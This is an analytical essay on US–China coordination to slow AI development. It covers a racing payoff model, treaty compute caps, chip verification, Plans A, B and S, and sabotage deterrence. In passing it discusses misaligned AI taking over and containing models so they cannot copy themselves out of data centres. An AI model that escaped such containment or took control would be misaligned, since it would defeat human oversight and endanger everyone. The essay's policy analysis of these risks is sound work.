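Millidge's hope for easy coordination rests on the premise that almost nobody gains from an unaligned explosion. A simple game shows what that requires. Two countries each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 4 from slower, safer AI. If either races, an explosion follows, and with probability p it ends in a disaster that costs both countries 20. Otherwise the winner gets 10 and the loser gets nothing. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Then

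payoff from racing alone = 10 × (1 − p) − 20p

payoff when both race = 5 × (1 − p) − 20p.

The values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

| What happens | Payoff to a country that thinks p is 50% | Payoff to a country that thinks p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races and its rival holds back | −5 | 7 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −10 | −2 |
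| Both race | −7.5 | 2.5 |

If both countries put the risk of disaster at 50%, neither wants to race against a rival that holds back, which is the situation Millidge had in mind. But a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since the disaster would hit it either way. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the country trusts its rival enough to do the same. The chance that the rival holds back has to be above about 22% when the risk is 50%, and above about 71% when the risk is 25%.

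If both sides put the risk at 10%, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and end up with 2.5 instead of the 4 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back would be worthless, but an agreement each side could check and enforce would benefit both.

Now suppose one country thinks the risk is 50% and the other thinks it is 10%. The optimistic country races. The cautious one expects this, so it races too, with an expected payoff of −7.5. By their own estimates, both would still do better under an enforceable agreement. But if the optimistic country also expects to win four races out of five, racing is worth 8 × 0.9 − 2 = 5.2 to it, and it would reject the agreement. A country that is behind has more reason to accept. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) suggests that China might agree to a joint slowdown partly because an enforced tie is better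 than losing.

Even people who have studied the question together can disagree this much. *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, has six authors. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that their estimates of the chance that misaligned AI takes over ranged from about 20% to 70% if the leading company slows down for only a few months. Millidge's premise may be correct, but coordination is easy only if the people in charge believe it and expect their rivals to act on it.

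### Capping computing power

Chips are the usual point of control because inspectors can count them, while an algorithm can be sent across a border in seconds. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings with power supplies that are easy to spot. Only a few factories make these chips, and a single Dutch company supplies the machines that print the most advanced ones. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, so an American rule alone would cover most of them.

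A compute cap is a legal or agreed ceiling on the computation used to train or run AI systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted one for the whole world, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The later draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, gives specific limits in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations in a training run:

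- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Outside monitored facilities, nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would then reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small secret cluster could therefore do work that should have been monitored, but a prohibited run would require either a long wait or far more chips, which are harder to hide.

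These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the ceiling. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale.

A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability, then after five years a run at the cap achieves what would once have taken 3⁵ = 243 times as much. The outcome depends heavily on the yearly rate:

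| Basis for the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Gain after five years | Ceiling needed by then to keep the original limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past progress in small models | 1.5 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Past progress at the frontier | 2.5 times | 98 times | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| Average used in the draft treaty | 3 times | 243 times | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Software that doubles in quality every 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 10,000 times | 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

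The first two rows use the rates that Gundlach and others found for small and large training runs. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the largest runs, so the slower rate may be more accurate, unless researchers respond to the cap by finding methods that suit small runs. The threefold rate comes from 2024 research and is probably out of date. The last row uses the recent pace in the calculations by Chan and colleagues, though not all of that progress necessarily reduces the compute needed for training.

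Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Even if efficiency tripled steadily each year, one chip could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years. To give the same assurance, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable even if possible. They reluctantly propose banning research towards more capable general AI as well.

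Another option, which Lifland favours, is to cap the computing power a company uses for research. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that leading companies use about half their computing power this way, and that cutting the share to around 10% would significantly slow the race. Human AI researchers guess that a tenfold cut would slow them by only 40%, so the effect might be modest at first. It would grow as research is automated, because automated researchers run on chips, and a company with a fifth of the computing power for research could run only a fifth as many.

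### Checking that everyone complies

Verification has to establish that known data centres are being used as their owners declare, and that nobody is hiding others. Six largely independent methods can be used to check declared sites. Three use hardware: security features built into the chips, devices that monitor the links between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering.

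Governments could use the human methods now, although whistleblowers take a much greater risk in some countries than in others. The hardware needs more work. Scher and colleagues say remote checks on chips are at an early stage, and would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for Plan A, the slowdown that *AI 2040* recommends, would take one or two years to prepare. Its cost seems unlikely to be the obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of a few billion dollars for the first devices, then 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

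Simple rules are easier to verify than detailed ones. Plan A starts by stopping all new training, so the devices only have to confirm that a data centre is running existing models, a check that reveals little about the models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also finds workable approaches to verifying international agreements, but expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

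Finding hidden chips is harder. In the *AI 2040* scenario, investigators trace the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of smuggling and discarded chips. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and governments offer money and legal amnesty in exchange for the rest.

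The scenario's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so an unmonitored 1% would be 2.8 million. If someone could run them all together, they would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six minutes. In practice, smuggled chips would be scattered and very difficult to combine, but the calculation still supports Scher and colleagues' view that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total.

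Research on algorithms is harder to detect than a large training run, because a good idea can start in a conversation and a small experiment leaves little trace. The proposal by Scher and colleagues relies on the small number of people with the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, whom governments could interview and monitor. It would also restrict permitted training runs to approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in one of those runs would be evidence of forbidden research.

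This part of the draft is outdated. The draft proposed a halt before AI could substantially automate AI research, and warned that after that point an agreement would also have to control how people run models, which requires more invasive checks. By August 2026, Anthropic's models were doing about a quarter of its research and development with only broad supervision. Interviewing every human expert would miss work that AI agents do on chips officially reserved for ordinary use.

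### Halting, slowing and sabotage

The draft treaty is a version of what the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, a long halt. In *AI 2040*, the project recommends Plan A, a slowdown that the United States and China would verify together, but does not predict that it will happen. Plan B is its fallback if negotiations fail. Under a fourth approach, which needs no agreement, each power threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to gain a decisive lead.

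| | What triggers it | Limits on AI | Enforcement | When faster development resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Plan S) | The US and China agree to stop before superintelligence is near | Ceilings on training, and a ban on research towards superintelligence | Inspections, export controls and sanctions, then disruption of illegal projects | After years of demonstrated success in alignment, with strong controls on misuse |
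| Plan A | The US proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts | A temporary training pause, then a capability ceiling that both countries raise together | Mutual audits, and data centres that either side can put out of action | When alignment is reliable, which the scenario places in 2040 |
| Plan B | China refuses and keeps racing | The US goes as slowly as its lead allows | Sabotage of Chinese projects, possibly including physical attacks | When the US judges its AI safe enough, or its lead runs out |
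| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival makes a bid for dominance | Whatever the other powers tolerate | Cyberattacks, and possibly strikes on data centres | No agreed condition |

Under Plan A, companies would publish almost everything about how they train models, while their customers' use would stay private. In the scenario, AI capabilities rise until the mid-2030s and then stop at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers spend the next few years using those systems to work on alignment, in data centres whose connections are too slow for a model to copy itself out. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such containment would fail against a superintelligence. The plan therefore applies Millidge's reasoning that people can contain a system whose abilities they have limited, and use the time this gives them to learn how to align a stronger one.

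The agreement's most unusual feature is meant to deter cheating. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, the US and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips there to stop the US from getting them. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Both China and the US would therefore know in advance that breaking the agreement meant losing much of their computing power.

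Plan B is a scenario without mutual checks. The US president takes control of a single project formed from the leading American laboratories, rivals can't verify what the project is doing, and cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage. The plan is presented with mixed feelings, because a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

Deterrence by sabotage, sometimes called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, resembles nuclear deterrence. Supporters think it already describes relations between the major powers, since a large AI project is relatively easy to damage. In the payoff table, a country that puts the risk at 10% expects a payoff of 7 from racing alone. If its rival had a 50% chance of wrecking the project and leaving the country with nothing, racing would be worth only 3.5, less than the 4 from holding back. But the rival has to notice the project in time, and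 a software-driven explosion could happen inside an existing data centre without new construction. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one country gaining a decisive military lead could provoke pre-emptive action. They want governments to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding automated research. This clarity would at least lower the chance of an attack by mistake.

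Lifland has estimated how the AI Futures Project's plans would go if a government attempted each of them from early 2029. According to Hamamoto, Lifland's median estimates for the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over are about six years under Plan A, two to three under Plan B and one in an unrestrained race. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B and 25% in a race. He says he is very unsure of the exact figures and confident only that Plan A is substantially better than Plan B or a race. The project has no matching estimate for Plan S, though the project's authors are sympathetic to that plan and think it might be better than Plan A.

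Supporters of Plan A prefer it to a complete halt because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so and produce less progress on alignment. Scher and colleagues reply that even five years might not be enough, and that relying on early human-level AI to solve alignment would be an irresponsible gamble because those systems might themselves be misaligned. The choice depends mainly on how long an agreement between the US and China could last and how much alignment research requires studying stronger models, and nobody has good evidence on either question.

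### How an agreement could fail

Agreements often end early. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. It also cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which it says lasted barely two years. A plan that needs decades of cooperation would require a much more durable agreement.

A secret project could also undermine an agreement from within. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding about 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on the permitted projects staying ahead, but Plan A's openness would give a secret project everyone else's published methods. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, so the ten-year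 figure is a weak basis for a treaty.

Even a successful slowdown can make a later explosion faster. If companies keep building data centres during the slowdown, they will have far more chips when it ends. Kokotajlo thinks there could be 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before the slowdown. In the earlier growth model, the speed of a fully automated loop is proportional to C^λ, where C is the amount of computing power. With λ = 0.5, ten times as many chips would shorten a one-year explosion to less than four months. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the world's computing power grows about 200-fold by 2034, which would shorten the same explosion to less than four weeks.

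*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this accumulated hardware "dry tinder". Its author thinks a simple slowdown is probably still better than none, but that managing a slowdown well matters more than having one. Plan A would therefore have countries destroy data centres built during the agreement if the agreement broke down. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips survive, and admit that a country could then break out quickly. If the chips and the factories were dismantled, the country might first need a decade or more to rebuild, but the economic cost would be much higher.

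Enforcement also concentrates power. The draft treaty puts the US and China in charge of an executive council, and its inspectors would track chips, training runs and individual researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse this power, but argue that the alternative is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a privately built superintelligence. Their comparison is reasonable for the draft treaty but harder to apply to Plan B, which deliberately puts the leading laboratories under the president.

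A long halt would also delay benefits such as medical discoveries, and could leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, including pandemics. People could keep finding uses for existing models, which would reduce the loss. In the AI Futures Project's version of Plan S, moving chips from training to everyday use roughly doubles the amount of AI people can use. The projected benefits of Plan A are far larger, including economic growth of about 50% in a single year. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth, so it would be unwise to count on it when estimating what a halt would sacrifice.

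### Where governments stand

The political will for any of these agreements is still missing. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. Even *AI 2040* considers Plan A unlikely. Hamamoto gives its authors' estimates as 3 to 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. All five authors who gave estimates think an almost unrestrained race is the most likely outcome.

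The main American initiative is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. These steps could improve safety inside each company and get companies used to outside scrutiny. But they don't limit computing power or the pace of research, give foreign inspectors a role, or bind Chinese developers.

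Lawfare reports that in June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. That shows a government can stop a company from offering a model, but it would need different powers and much more information to limit research inside the company.

Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Lifland hopes an early pause would also show China that the US is serious. In the payoff table, holding back first is dangerous only if the rival keeps racing long enough to win. If the American lead is still about six months, the US could pause for a month or two to test China's response and still be ahead if China refused.
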